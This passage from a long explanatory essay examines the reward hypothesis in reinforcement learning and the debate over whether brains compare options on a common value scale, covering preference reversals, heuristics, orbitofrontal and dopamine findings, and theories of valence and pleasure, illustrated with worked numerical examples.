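Suppose Anna has one drink at home and one at the office each day. She wants tea in one place and coffee in the other, and doesn't mind which way round. Let *h* be the reward for a drink at home and *o* the reward for one at the office. Her two acceptable days are worth

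*h*(tea) + *o*(coffee) and *h*(coffee) + *o*(tea),

and the two unacceptable days are worth

*h*(tea) + *o*(tea) and *h*(coffee) + *o*(coffee).

Both pairs of days contain the same four numbers, so they add up to the same total. If each acceptable day is worth 10, the unacceptable days add up to 20, so at least one of them is worth 10 or more. No choice of numbers makes the acceptable days equally good and better than both of the others.

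Such exceptions do not have to be contrived. Abel and colleagues chose sets of acceptable policies at random in small artificial environments. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, they found some sets that no Markov reward could express.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly what the hypothesis requires when rewards are Markov. Preferences between sequences of events have to meet five conditions, four of which are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, applied to gambles over sequences.

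The fifth condition concerns time. Putting the same event before two sequences must multiply the difference in value between them by a number from 0 to 1, which depends only on that event. If *t* is the event and *s* the sequence that follows, their combined value *u* is then

*u*(*t*, then *s*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*) × *u*(*s*),

where *r*(*t*) is the event's reward and *γ*(*t*) its discount factor. Suppose a good afternoon is worth 10 and a dull one 4, and that a morning cup of tea has a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Tea followed by the good afternoon is worth 1 + 9 = 10, and tea followed by the dull one is worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. The difference has shrunk from 6 to 5.4. It could shrink to nothing, but it could never change direction.

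Anna's rule about drinks breaks the fifth condition because coffee at the office is better if she had tea at home and worse if she had coffee. Promises can break it in the same way, since the visit may be better than the concert only if Anna has promised to visit.

We can solve this problem by treating Anna's memories as part of her current situation. Bowling and colleagues also point out that the first four conditions are enough if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. This makes the hypothesis easier to defend but less informative, because a reward that can depend on anything in a person's past rules out very little.

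Von Neumann and Morgenstern's requirement that people can rank any two gambles also excludes goals that a person can't compare. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject the idea of incommensurable goals, which Raz and Williams defended. Using several reward numbers instead of one allows more goals. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that some set of such numbers can pick out any collection of acceptable policies, as long as the policies involve no chance. For Anna, one number could count teas and another coffees, and a day would be acceptable if she had at least one of each.

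Psychologists have found that people's choices often violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that someone's goals are different from how they pursue them, so irrational behaviour doesn't refute their account. This is a fair reply, but it means their theorem doesn't show that people maximise reward. To check whether a person's goals meet the five conditions, we would first have to separate the goals from the planner.

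### Rewards identified in advance

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) made the bolder claim that abilities such as knowledge, learning and perception all serve to maximise reward, in natural as well as artificial intelligence. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objected that the paper mainly repeated that it was consistent with what we observe. The objection is strong for people and animals, because any behaviour is consistent with some reward function. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply by other researchers, disputed that a reward expressed as a single number is sufficient.

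We can test the claim that people maximise reward only if we identify the reward, or the way people pursue it, independently of the choices we want to explain. Economists who use revealed preference specify the way people pursue reward by assuming that they choose what they rank highest. Meehl's Martian identified the reward in one maze, then used it to predict behaviour elsewhere.

We could do the same for Anna's drinks. Suppose she rated tea at 7 and coffee at 4 in blind tastings the week before. If her ratings measure what she is after, and nothing else about Wednesday was different, then her choice of coffee that day is evidence that she doesn't always maximise it. We could use brain recordings instead of ratings, but only if they measure value, which Hayden and Niv question.

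## Does the brain compare options by value? 2011–2026

If a single inner value determined both which gamble Anna chooses and what price she puts on each, her choices and prices should agree. Suppose she can have a 90% chance of £10 or a 10% chance of £90, and she picks the first. We then ask for the lowest price at which she would sell each gamble, and she says £8 for the first and £12 for the second. Her choice implies that she values the first gamble more, but her prices imply that she values the second more.

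Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who began studying reversals between choices and prices in the early 1970s, concluded that people construct a preference when asked for one rather than looking up a stored value, so the answer depends partly on the question.

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), Hayden and Niv drew on this view to argue that people and animals usually choose without computing values on a common scale. They accept that the brain may be able to compute such values when it needs them. But choices also depend on which option people look at longer, and on a tendency to press the same button again. If we count every such influence as a change in value, we can find a value to explain any choice, and the explanation becomes circular.

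However, people could construct their preferences and still use a common scale. A surveyor works out a house's value on the day and might reach a different figure after noticing some damp, but both figures would be in pounds. Reversals are evidence against fixed, stored values, but to show that people use no common scale, critics also need to explain how else people decide.

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, add evidence that people find some trade-offs difficult. In one experiment they cite, how much people paid to relieve pain depended heavily on how much money they had available. This contrasts with the orderly trade-off between pay and pain that Cabanac found, but the reason may be that a pound is worth less to someone who has more to spend. In other experiments, people comparing two flats could say that they "cannot compare" them, and did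 so almost 20% of the time. They mostly gave this answer when they would otherwise have said they were indifferent, so some apparent ties may be failures to compare.

### Theories with and without values

In 2011 Ivo Vlaev and colleagues sorted psychological theories of choice into three classes, which Walasek and Brown summarise:

1. *Value first.* Anna gives the concert and the visit a value each, without comparing them, and takes the one with the higher value.
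2. *Comparison with values.* She still places both evenings on one scale, but where she places the concert depends on what she compares it with.
3. *Comparison without values.* She compares the evenings directly and never gives either an overall value.

Preference reversals are a problem mainly for the first class. Most of the later dispute is about whether the second or third class describes people better.

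*Decision by sampling* is a theory that uses only rankings. To judge her salary, Anna recalls some other salaries and counts how many are lower than hers. If two are lower and six are higher, her salary scores 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The score is the same whether the six higher salaries exceed hers by £1,000 or £1 million, so the score is not a common currency in the full sense.

### Choosing one attribute at a time

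Hayden and Niv think people often rely on *heuristics*, simple rules that ignore some of the available information. Someone using the *priority heuristic* compares options on the most important attribute first. If the difference is large enough, they choose on that basis. Otherwise, they move on to the next attribute.

Suppose Anna is looking for a flat. She takes the cheaper of two flats if their rents differ by more than £50, and otherwise takes the larger one.

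| Flat | Monthly rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | £800 | 40 m² |
| B | £840 | 50 m² |
| C | £880 | 60 m² |

She prefers B to A and C to B, because in each pair the rents are close and the flat she prefers is larger. But she prefers A to C, because A is £80 cheaper. She can follow this rule without deciding how much a square metre is worth. Even if she followed it without mistakes, no utility function would fit her choices.

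Hayden and Niv use honeybees to explain why a brain that works like this might still seem to contain value signals. A swarm looking for a new home sends scouts to possible sites, which differ in about 20 ways, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout checks only three or four of these and signals how good the site seems. Sites with enthusiastic scouts attract more scouts, until the swarm settles on one. The scouts' signals correlate with a site's overall quality, even though no bee has calculated that quality. Brain activity could correlate with value for the same reason.

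Heuristics are less helpful when options have little in common. Flats all have a rent and a size, but it is unclear which attribute Anna should use to compare a concert with a visit to a sick friend. Walasek and Brown report that defenders of value signals raised this objection against a similar rule, and added that people choose between very different goods all the time.

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, accepts that people using a heuristic don't choose directly by value, but asks how they decide which heuristic to use. He thinks they compare the expected benefits and drawbacks of different ways of deciding. On his account, people choose a method by its value and then use it to choose an option.

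Suppose choosing the right flat is worth 10 units to Anna. Comparing every feature leads her to the right flat 90% of the time but takes time and effort equivalent to 3 units. A quick rule is right 70% of the time and takes the equivalent of 0.5 units. The full comparison is worth (0.9 × 10) − 3 = 6 and the quick rule (0.7 × 10) − 0.5 = 6.5, so she should use the rule. If the right flat were worth 20 units, the figures would be 15 and 13.5, and she should compare every feature. But if the full comparison were no more accurate than the rule, she should use the rule however much the right flat was worth.

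Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman found this pattern when people could either plan ahead or rely on what had worked before. Larger rewards led people to plan more, but only when planning improved their results. A simple rule such as "plan when the stakes are high" would predict more planning even when it didn't help. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths also found that a model in which people learn the value of each strategy predicted their choice of strategy better than three simpler models did.

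These experiments support a common scale for methods of deciding, whereas Shizgal and Conover argued for a common scale for sugar and brain stimulation. Anna's brain might compare the benefits of careful thought and a quick rule without comparing the concert with the visit.

### Brain signals that depend on the alternatives

Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fire at rates that vary with an option's value, but Hayden and Niv doubt that these rates measure value. In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found that such neurons in monkeys responded to the same reward weakly when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. If the response already reflects a comparison, it can't be the value the brain uses to make that comparison.

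Later studies found the same difficulty when monkeys saw one option at a time. Responses to the first option varied with its value, but responses to the second varied with the difference in value between the two options.

Defenders usually reply that the neurons are adjusting to the range of values on offer. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that changing this range did not change which juices monkeys preferred. If the brain compared the adjusted firing rates directly, a change in range should have biased the monkeys' choices, so the paper concludes that a later stage must correct for the adjustment.

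Hayden and Niv also point out that some orbitofrontal neurons fire faster as value rises and others fire more slowly, while most show no relation to value. They suggest that the neurons may represent which reward is on offer, not how good it is. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, offer another explanation. They simulated a network in which one layer of cells represents an object's features and a second combines them into a value. Under settings that matched the weak overall link with value in human brain scans, an average of 52% of the cells showed a positive relation to value, compared with 54% in an earlier set of recordings from monkeys. We might therefore see mixed responses in a region that constructs values, though the simulation doesn't show that the orbitofrontal cortex is one.

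Experiments with options that have several parts have given conflicting results. In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2019), monkeys chose between combinations of two juices. One monkey chose 0.8 ml of blackcurrant juice alone as often as 0.3 ml of blackcurrant with 0.3 ml of grape. Some orbitofrontal neurons responded about equally to combinations that a monkey liked equally, and more strongly to a preferred combination even if it contained less of one juice. *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021) found that responses also changed as the monkeys drank and lost interest in one reward more than the other.

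These neurons seem to combine both juices into one signal. However, in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) used separate pictures for different attributes of an option and tracked where monkeys looked. Neurons represented the value of the attribute the monkey was attending to, regardless of the option's other attributes. This is closer to what critics of the common currency would expect. The brain may both combine attributes and compare them separately, depending on how the experimenter presents the options.

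### Separating value from preference

Hayden and Niv argue that even if researchers found neurons whose firing matched a monkey's preferences perfectly, this would not show that the neurons measure value. To find out, researchers would need to check whether the firing matches value or preference in a case where the two differ. But they have no measure of value apart from preference. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem", because there is no outside reference point against which to calibrate value.

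They think value and preference probably differ. Tom Schonberg and colleagues have shown that researchers can make people choose an item more often by directing attention to it, without changing what the item offers. When preferences change this way, activity in brain areas associated with value changes too.

Sripada defines value by its role in choice, so for him anything that moves an option up the scale the brain uses to choose raises its value. This answers the objection only if we can identify the scale without looking at the choice it is meant to explain. Ballesta's experiments with electrical stimulation partly meet this condition, because the researchers used the range of juices on offer to predict how a current would change monkeys' choices. They still had to use other choices to work out what the juices were worth.

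Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. Researchers would teach an animal that each of two pictures is followed by 0.1 ml of juice and a third by 0.2 ml. They would then show the first two pictures together for the first time. If neurons measure value, they should respond to the pair as they do to the third picture. Preferably, the response should also stay the same when researchers make the animal prefer a picture without changing the reward, such as by showing it repeatedly.

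This test has the advantage that both offers are for the same total amount of juice, so they should have the same value even if the second 0.1 ml is worth less than the first. But neurons that tracked only the expected volume would also pass. Researchers would have to repeat the test with different kinds of reward to provide evidence for a common currency.

Nobody had run the test when Hayden and Niv proposed it, and nobody appears to have run it in full since. Cross, Webb and O'Doherty ran the closest human experiment in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?* (2025). They asked 14 people to bid for foods, small consumer goods and pairs of these items, then scanned each person's brain during more than 900 choices.

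As in FitzGerald and colleagues' experiment, people valued most combinations at less than the sum of the separate items. In the researchers' simplest model,

*value of pair* = 0.83 + 0.73 × *value of first item* + 0.73 × *value of second item*,

with values in dollars. Two items worth $5 each would therefore be worth about $8.13 together instead of $10. A computer program that had learned to read the value of single items from brain activity could also predict the value of pairs, which suggests that the brain represents both in a similar way. But activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex matched an item's value relative to other single items, or a pair's value relative to other pairs, better than it matched the value in dollars. A $4 snack and a $4 pair could then produce different signals, even though the trials came in random order.

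The result supports a shared code but not an absolute scale. It also does not meet Hayden and Niv's test, because Cross and colleagues had to infer each pair's value from people's bids and did not try to change preferences while keeping the rewards the same.

### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

An animal can also learn which action is best without storing the value of each action. One method uses two parts, a *critic* and an *actor*. The critic learns to estimate the average reward in a situation, and the actor stores how strongly the animal tends to perform each action. The tendency to perform an action increases when it brings more reward than the critic's estimate and decreases when it brings less.

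In Hayden and Niv's example, four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. If an animal starts by trying them equally often, it gets an average of (1 + 2 + 3 + 3) ÷ 4 = 2.25 drops. The table shows the first prediction errors and one possible set of tendencies at the end of learning.

| Action | Drops of juice | First error | Final tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | −0.25 | 0 |
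| Third | 3 | +0.75 | 1 |
| Fourth | 3 | +0.75 | 0 |

The animal learns to avoid the first two actions. The last two are equally good, but chance may give one of them a lead that grows until the animal always chooses it. The final tendencies don't show that the fourth action pays as much as the third, or that the second pays more than the first. The critic doesn't show this either, because it stores only the average for the situation.

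Some human choices fit this account. Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. People later tended to choose the better of the losing options over the worse of the winning options. Learning what each option was worth would not explain this preference, but learning to favour one option in each pair and avoid the other would. They might instead have learned values relative to each pair, but those values would not be on a common scale.

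Experiments on rats also suggest that practised choices may not require the orbitofrontal cortex, the region most closely associated with value. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, describe rats that used touch screens to choose between different kinds and amounts of food pellets. Shutting down the outer part of the region didn't change the choices of well-trained rats. But if the rats had just eaten their fill of one pellet, shutting it down stopped them from adjusting their choices in the normal way. Rats with this part shut down also took longer to settle on a preference between new pairs of pellets.

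We would expect this if trained rats followed a learned policy and needed to work out values only when something changed, although another part of the brain might have stored the values. Zhou and colleagues think the orbitofrontal cortex mainly represents the structure of a task, including which events follow which, and that the brain can use this structure to predict value, among other things.

### A teaching signal without value

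Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a signal in mice that seems to teach habits without using reward. The mice heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones and had to go to a port on the left or right to get a reward. The researchers measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the back part of a region where other dopamine signals carry reward prediction errors.

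They concluded that dopamine there carries an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action an animal takes, counted as 1, and the predicted probability of that action. If a mouse hears a sound and goes left when the predicted probability of going left was 0.3, the error is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Once the mouse has learned to go left after that sound, the probability might be 0.9 and the error only 0.1.

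The measurements fitted this description. The signal shrank as the mice learned the task, and it was smaller when a mouse had made the same movement after the same sound the time before. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Unexpectedly large or small rewards made no clear difference to it. When the researchers artificially released dopamine in this area as mice responded to a sound, the mice became more likely to repeat that movement after that sound.

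Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who led the research, said in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way brain learns* that an established preference lets an animal bypass its "value-based system". But an action prediction error strengthens whatever the animal already does, including its mistakes. Greenstreet and colleagues found that an animal can't learn to seek rewards from this signal alone. Reward prediction errors first have to make the correct action more common, and action prediction errors can then turn it into a habit. The habits that Troland attributed to past pleasure would need a similar second mechanism to grow stronger without further pleasure.

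In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found another role for dopamine that doesn't depend on reward. When rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, dopamine release reflected errors in predicting the cues. Evidence that dopamine helps an animal learn therefore doesn't by itself show that the animal is learning values.

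Sripada replies that methods for learning a policy still use a common currency during learning. To decide whether and how much to strengthen an action, the animal has to add up the rewards that followed it, which may include food, safety and company. The animal can then act on the finished policy without calculating values, so it responds faster.

Hayden and Niv had already accepted that reinforcement learning requires some common measure for adding up rewards. They deny that animals must store a value for each option and compare those values when they choose. Sripada's reply therefore defends a common currency that is used earlier, during learning, rather than at the moment of choice. The reply also doesn't apply to the action prediction error, which uses no reward, though that signal seems to depend on other learning that uses reward.

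Sripada also makes a weaker argument, that the best policy carries information about value because it identifies the actions with the highest expected value. But he requires a common currency to show the size of values or of the differences between them, and a policy needn't do this. In the juice example, the final tendencies would be the same if the best action earned 300 drops.

Comparing options by value is also difficult when a learned policy conflicts with a plan. Suppose planning gives option A a value of 12 and option B a value of 4, while habit favours B without producing a value to compare with 12. Sripada answers, as he does for heuristics, that the brain can compare how much it expects to gain by following each system, based on that system's past accuracy, speed and effort. He accepts that the evidence for this is not yet decisive.

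### Comparable only for a purpose

Walasek and Brown make a more basic objection. They argue that we can compare two options only with respect to some goal or standard, which they call a *covering value*, and that no higher standard ranks all the others.

Walasek and Brown give the example of a university choosing between two job candidates. Candidate A has an *h*-index of 62, meaning that 62 of A's papers have at least 62 citations each, and an average teaching score of 4 out of 10. Candidate B has an *h*-index of 40 and an average teaching score of 7. The university should choose A if it cares only about research and B if it cares only about teaching. Walasek and Brown say that if it cares about both, there is no fact about whether a lead of 22 on one measure outweighs a lead of 3 on the other.

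People can still make trade-offs within one covering value, such as teaching ability. Suppose a one-unit increase in extraversion improves someone's teaching by 0.7 units, and the same increase in conscientiousness improves it by 0.4. A candidate who is one unit more extraverted and one unit less conscientious than a rival should be the better teacher by 0.3 units. But research ability would need a different calculation, and Walasek and Brown deny that we can add the two results together.

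When several covering values matter, they think people must either pick one or count how many values each option is best on. Counting can produce the inconsistencies that psychologists observe. Suppose three flats compete on seven features, and flat 1 is best on three while flats 2 and 3 are each best on two. Flat 1 wins the count. But if someone else takes flat 2, flat 3 may beat flat 1 on four of the seven features. Elections can go wrong in the same way. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, including that removing a losing option should not change the winner.

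The psychologist Jonathan Baron objected that some trade-offs between very different things are easy. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would accept a treatment that raised her risk of miscarriage by 0.00001. Walasek and Brown reply that she needn't be weighing the two on one scale, since she could follow a rule such as ignoring very small risks. Such a rule would explain this case, but it would less easily explain a willingness to accept steadily larger risks of miscarriage as the infection became more dangerous.

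Walasek and Brown acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a universal scale doesn't exist. They argue that preference reversals and difficult choices are less surprising without one. They also need to explain why one covering value rather than another matters to a person at a given moment.

In 2019 Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield suggested that animals track several internal states, such as hunger and thirst, and try to bring each closer to a desired level. Water is then valuable to a thirsty person but worth little once they have drunk enough. The same idea can apply to goals such as finishing a degree. The idea explains why values change with circumstances, but a person who is both hungry and thirsty still needs a way to decide which shortfall matters more.

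Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a rule for choosing goals. People, he suggests, favour goals that will turn out better than they currently estimate. Let *V* be the reward that pursuing a goal would really bring, and *V̂* the person's present estimate of it. The attraction of the goal is then

*U* = *V* − *V̂*.

If learning a song would bring Anna 8 units and her present estimate is 5, its attraction is 3. Once she has mastered it and her estimate rises to 8, the attraction is 0 and she looks for something new. Gershman also allows a mixture of *U* and *V*, so people can keep pursuing things they already know to be good.

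Gershman cites an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds could take a pencil within easy reach or jump for a higher one. When an adult asked them to fetch a pencil, most took the easy one. When the adult invited them to play a game to get a pencil, they tended to jump. Gershman thinks that children at play choose goals from which they can learn, then pursue those goals efficiently. The experiment fits his formula but doesn't test its details, and he hasn't yet turned the idea into a complete working method. In particular, Anna would need a way to tell that her estimate was too low before she had tried the song.

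In Gershman's theory, people have no fixed set of rewards, but they still compare goals by a single number, which replaces reward as the common currency. He also notes that we could rewrite any theory of this kind with a fixed reward by treating the person's inner state as part of the situation, much as Bowling and colleagues did with memory.

### How a common scale can produce inconsistent choices

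Adding an option can change people's choice between two others. Suppose people are about equally likely to choose either of two job candidates, A, who has an excellent personality but a poor work ethic, and B, who has the reverse. In the *similarity effect*, adding a third candidate, S, who is very like A, takes many choices away from A but hardly any from B.

Suppose A and B each got 50% of the choices before S became an option. If each candidate had a fixed value and people chose between them by a formula like the one FitzGerald and colleagues used for cash and mugs, S would take equal shares from A and B.

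| Candidate | Before S applies | With S, fixed values | With S, similarity effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| B | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| S | – | 33% | 25% |

Walasek and Brown think results like this are hard to explain if people use a common currency, because a common currency should fix the rate at which personality trades off against work ethic. Sripada replies that their criticism applies to economists' *axiomatic* theories, in which utility only summarises consistent preferences. In his own *mechanistic* theory, value is an internal quantity that produces preferences, and the process that produces value need not be consistent.

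He illustrates this with *multi-attribute decision field theory*, which describes a choice in four steps:

1. The person's attention settles on one attribute, partly by chance.
2. They compare each pair of candidates on that attribute.
3. They add each candidate's advantage or disadvantage to a running total, with some random error.
4. Their attention moves on, and the process repeats until one candidate's total reaches a threshold.

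When people think about work ethic, B gains a clear advantage over A and S. When they think about personality, A and S both gain, and which of them is ahead depends on random error. If attention favours each attribute in half of all decisions, B wins 50% of them and A and S win 25% each, as in the table.

The model shows that people could have a common scale and still choose inconsistently, but not that they do have one, because its third step assumes that a lead in personality and a lead in work ethic can be added together. Walasek and Brown would attribute the effect to different people, or the same people at different times, choosing by different covering values.

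They predict that context effects would disappear if an experimenter told people which covering value to use. That result wouldn't decide between the two explanations, because Sripada could say that the instruction had fixed people's attention on one attribute. A better test would hold attention steady and gradually increase B's lead in work ethic. If people add up advantages, they should choose B more often as its lead grows, even when they spend no longer thinking about work ethic. If they only rank the candidates on each attribute, the size of the lead should make no difference.

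### Are Sripada's refinements harder to refute?

Critics often say that the common currency view is unfalsifiable. Sripada answers that it depends on specific claims about how people learn, compare options and choose between strategies, and that evidence could show any of these claims to be wrong.

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| People compare options by value when they choose | Their choices depend on which option is better on each attribute, but never on how much better |
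| Animals use a common currency while learning | They learn to balance food against safety without any signal that combines the two |
| People use value to choose a method of deciding | After plenty of practice, they keep using a quick rule when a slower method would earn them much more than it costs |

Each claim can be tested, and Kool and colleagues' experiments could have counted against the third. Sripada also accepts that the common currency view would be false in any area of life where strong evidence showed that people use fixed rules or rankings.

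The general view is harder to refute than the simple version it replaces. If researchers find no values at the moment of choice, a supporter can look for them in earlier learning. If the options have no values, a supporter can suggest that the methods of choosing between them do. Hedonists have the same flexibility when they can appeal to anticipated, present or past pleasure. Sripada says the view would be false if evidence overturned "all, or most" of the specific claims, but this leaves it unclear how many failures would be enough.

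Supporters can avoid this problem by saying in advance which version applies to a choice. If they say that Anna compared the concert with the visit by value, they need evidence that she assigned a value to each option that evening. It wouldn't be enough to show that rewards had shaped her habits years before, or that she had weighed whether the decision was worth thinking about.

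## Pleasure as what makes an option attractive, 2018–2026

The common currency that Sripada defends need not be felt. In *Valence and Value*, Carruthers (2018) took up the more hedonic idea that the currency is valence, the pleasant or unpleasant aspect that pains, emotions, moods and felt desires share. In later work he argues that pleasure and displeasure determine most choices, but denies that people are seeking pleasure.

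### From an imagined evening to a choice

For Anna's evening, the account has four steps:

1. She imagines going to the concert and imagines visiting her friend.
2. Systems in her brain that assess value respond to each imagined evening with some pleasure or displeasure.
3. That valence becomes part of how she represents each evening, so that the visit, say, looks more attractive than the concert.
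4. She usually chooses the evening with the best overall valence, unless it conflicts with a goal she already has.

The pleasure in the second step occurs while Anna is deciding. Carruthers says in *Human Motives* (2024) that she doesn't have to believe the visit will bring her any pleasure later. His account therefore relies on present pleasure, as Schlick's did.

Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, follows neuroscientists who think that the brain also takes account of how likely each outcome is and how much effort it requires. Expected effort has its own negative valence. Suppose Anna is pleased to degree 8 by the thought of comforting her friend, she thinks there is a 75% chance of finding her friend awake, and the effort of the bus journey counts as −2. The visit then scores (0.75 × 8) − 2 = 4. If the concert pleases her to degree 5, is certain to go ahead and requires effort worth −1.5,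 it scores 3.5, so she should choose the visit.

In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers defines a desire as a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. Many philosophers instead define pleasure in terms of desire, as an experience that someone wants to have or to continue. He objects that people often enjoy finishing a tedious task without wanting to go on with it or start another. Philosophers have also long disputed whether the desire or the pleasure at the prospect comes first. On Carruthers's definition neither does, because the pleasure is part of the desire.

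People sometimes act on urges that don't depend on pleasant or unpleasant feelings. When someone meets a bear, the brain's assessment of the danger produces an unpleasant feeling and, separately, an urge to run. Carruthers uses this to explain how someone can want without liking, or like without wanting. It also limits his account, because a person who simply acts on such an urge has not chosen by valence. Resisting the urge takes effort, which is unpleasant, so the urge can still affect a decision indirectly.

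Carruthers also allows valence to be unconscious. One of his examples is the reward signal the gut sends the brain in response to sugar and fat. Another is a bored proofreader who reads the word "island" and suddenly starts daydreaming about a Caribbean holiday. On his account, the word revived memories of the holiday, and their positive valence drew the proofreader's attention before the memories became conscious. This makes the theory harder to test with ratings, since people could truthfully report no pleasure even when valence had affected their choice.

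He prefers to call valence a "common scale" rather than a common currency. Positive valence depends especially on networks that link the ventral striatum with parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. Negative valence depends mostly on the amygdala, the anterior insula and other parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. He therefore doubts Troland's view that pleasure and displeasure lie on a single dimension with a neutral point in the middle. They are more like a shop's income and debts, which the owner can record in separate books and still compare because both are in pounds.

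### What is a pleasant thought?

Whether this account leads to hedonism depends on what valence is. Philosophers have proposed that it is a felt quality, a command or a representation of value, and the command theory has two versions. The table applies each view to the pleasure Anna takes in the thought of comforting her friend.

| Theory of valence | What Anna's pleasure is | What it implies about her motives |
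|---|---|---|
| Felt quality | A feature that makes her experience good in itself | Hedonism, if such features are all that attract her |
| Command about the experience | "More of this experience!" | Hedonism, if valence underlies all her decisions |
| Command about the object | "More comfort for my friend!" | She can want her friend's comfort for its own sake |
| Representation of value | An impression that her friend's comfort is good | She can want her friend's comfort for its own sake |

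Morillo treated pleasure as a felt quality. Carruthers holds that hedonism follows if pleasure is an intrinsically good property of experience, since the visit would then attract Anna through something good in her own mind. A critic could object that a pleasant thought might move Anna without being her goal, just as coal drives James's steamship without being the purpose of the voyage.

Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward proposed in 2019 that valence is a command about the experience it belongs to. *Beyond good and bad* (Barlassina 2020) gives the content of a pleasant experience as "Get more of me!" and of an unpleasant one as "Get less of me!" On this theory, a toothache is unpleasant because it includes a command to get rid of that experience. Manolo Martínez had earlier suggested that the commands concern objects, so that the pleasure of eating an apple has the content "Get more of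 this apple!"

Carruthers argues that Barlassina's version leads to hedonism. If valence is a command to have more or less of an experience, and valence underlies every decision, then people make every decision to secure experiences for themselves. But in *Valence*, Barlassina denies that valence underlies everything people do. He thinks most motivation to change the world arises without it. For example, some hunger feels neither pleasant nor unpleasant but still moves people to eat.

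Carruthers thinks that pleasure represents its object as good and displeasure represents its object as bad. *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"* (2024), a short post about his book, gives the example of a ripe strawberry. The pleasure of its taste represents the strawberry as good, in a way that resembles perception and requires no concept of goodness. This goodness is adaptive value, which he explains as a contribution to *inclusive fitness*, roughly an animal's success in passing on its genes, including through its relatives.

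This theory allows for altruism because what seems good to Anna is her friend's comfort. Her pleasure occurs in her mind but is about that comfort, just as her experience of a red strawberry occurs in her mind but is about the strawberry. On this view, someone who saves a life acts because saving it seems valuable in itself, not because they expect to feel good. Duty can motivate people in the same way, as when breaking a promise seems bad in itself.

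The link with fitness doesn't make these motives selfish, since Anna isn't thinking about her genes. But it has the odd consequence that if visiting an unrelated friend did nothing for her fitness, her impression that the visit was good would seem to be a kind of illusion. She would still be an altruist, because her motive depends on what seems good to her.

### Commands or impressions of value?

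On all these theories, Anna will usually choose the option with the better valence, so evidence that pleasure predicts choice can't show which theory is right. Barlassina and Carruthers argue instead about cases in which feelings and judgements of value seem to diverge.

In one of Barlassina's cases, a general and a saint have saved a village, and both feel proud when the villagers celebrate them. The general enjoys his pride, but the saint finds hers unpleasant because she believes a servant of God should be humble. Carruthers seems to imply that if pride represents what they did as good, it should please them both.

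Carruthers replies that the saint makes two assessments. The deed seems good to her, but being proud of it seems to betray everything she stands for, and this second assessment produces a strong negative valence. Barlassina had anticipated such an answer and objected that the saint should then have mixed feelings, whereas in the example she feels no pleasure at all. But the saint is invented, and a real saint might well have mixed feelings.

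Ordinary pains give the command theory better support. Someone with a twisted ankle wants to be rid of the pain as well as the injury. Barlassina also describes someone who eats a hot pepper and gulps down milk despite knowing that their mouth is undamaged. They drink to end the sensation, as the theory predicts if pain is a command to have less of that sensation. Carruthers can answer that the mouth still seems to be in a bad state, much as an optical illusion persists after we learn the truth. On his theory, people can also assess their own experiences, so the burning itself can seem bad.

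Carruthers has three main objections to the command theory. First, he thinks commands are unnecessary because treating valence as a representation of value is enough to explain its role in learning and choice. Second, a command to have less of an experience should make people look away from a gruesome accident, but many can't help looking. Third, he argues that such commands should appear in brain areas that plan movements or keep goals active, whereas researchers find valence elsewhere. This last argument depends on the brain handling a command as vague as "do something to get less of this" in the same areas as more specific plans.

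Imagination raises another problem for Barlassina. If imagining pizza is pleasant because it includes a command to have more of that experience, a hungry customer could obey by just imagining more pizza. Barlassina answers that the brain's decision system treats real and imagined tastes as the same type of experience, and that the customer is trying to decide what to order. Imagining more pizza would satisfy the command, but the customer still wouldn't have decided what to order.

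They also disagree about people who die for a cause. Carruthers argued in 2018 that the world after a revolution can seem better to such people than staying alive without one, although they won't be there to enjoy it. Barlassina replies that they may imagine enjoying it through a group they identify with. Studies of religious fundamentalists, insurgents and tribal warriors have found that extreme self-sacrifice tends to follow intense shared experiences that make people feel at one with their group. These findings are evidence that belonging matters, but not that fighters imagine feeling pleasure after their deaths. They may have come to care about the group's survival for its own sake. Batson and Cialdini's dispute over helping raised the same difficulty.

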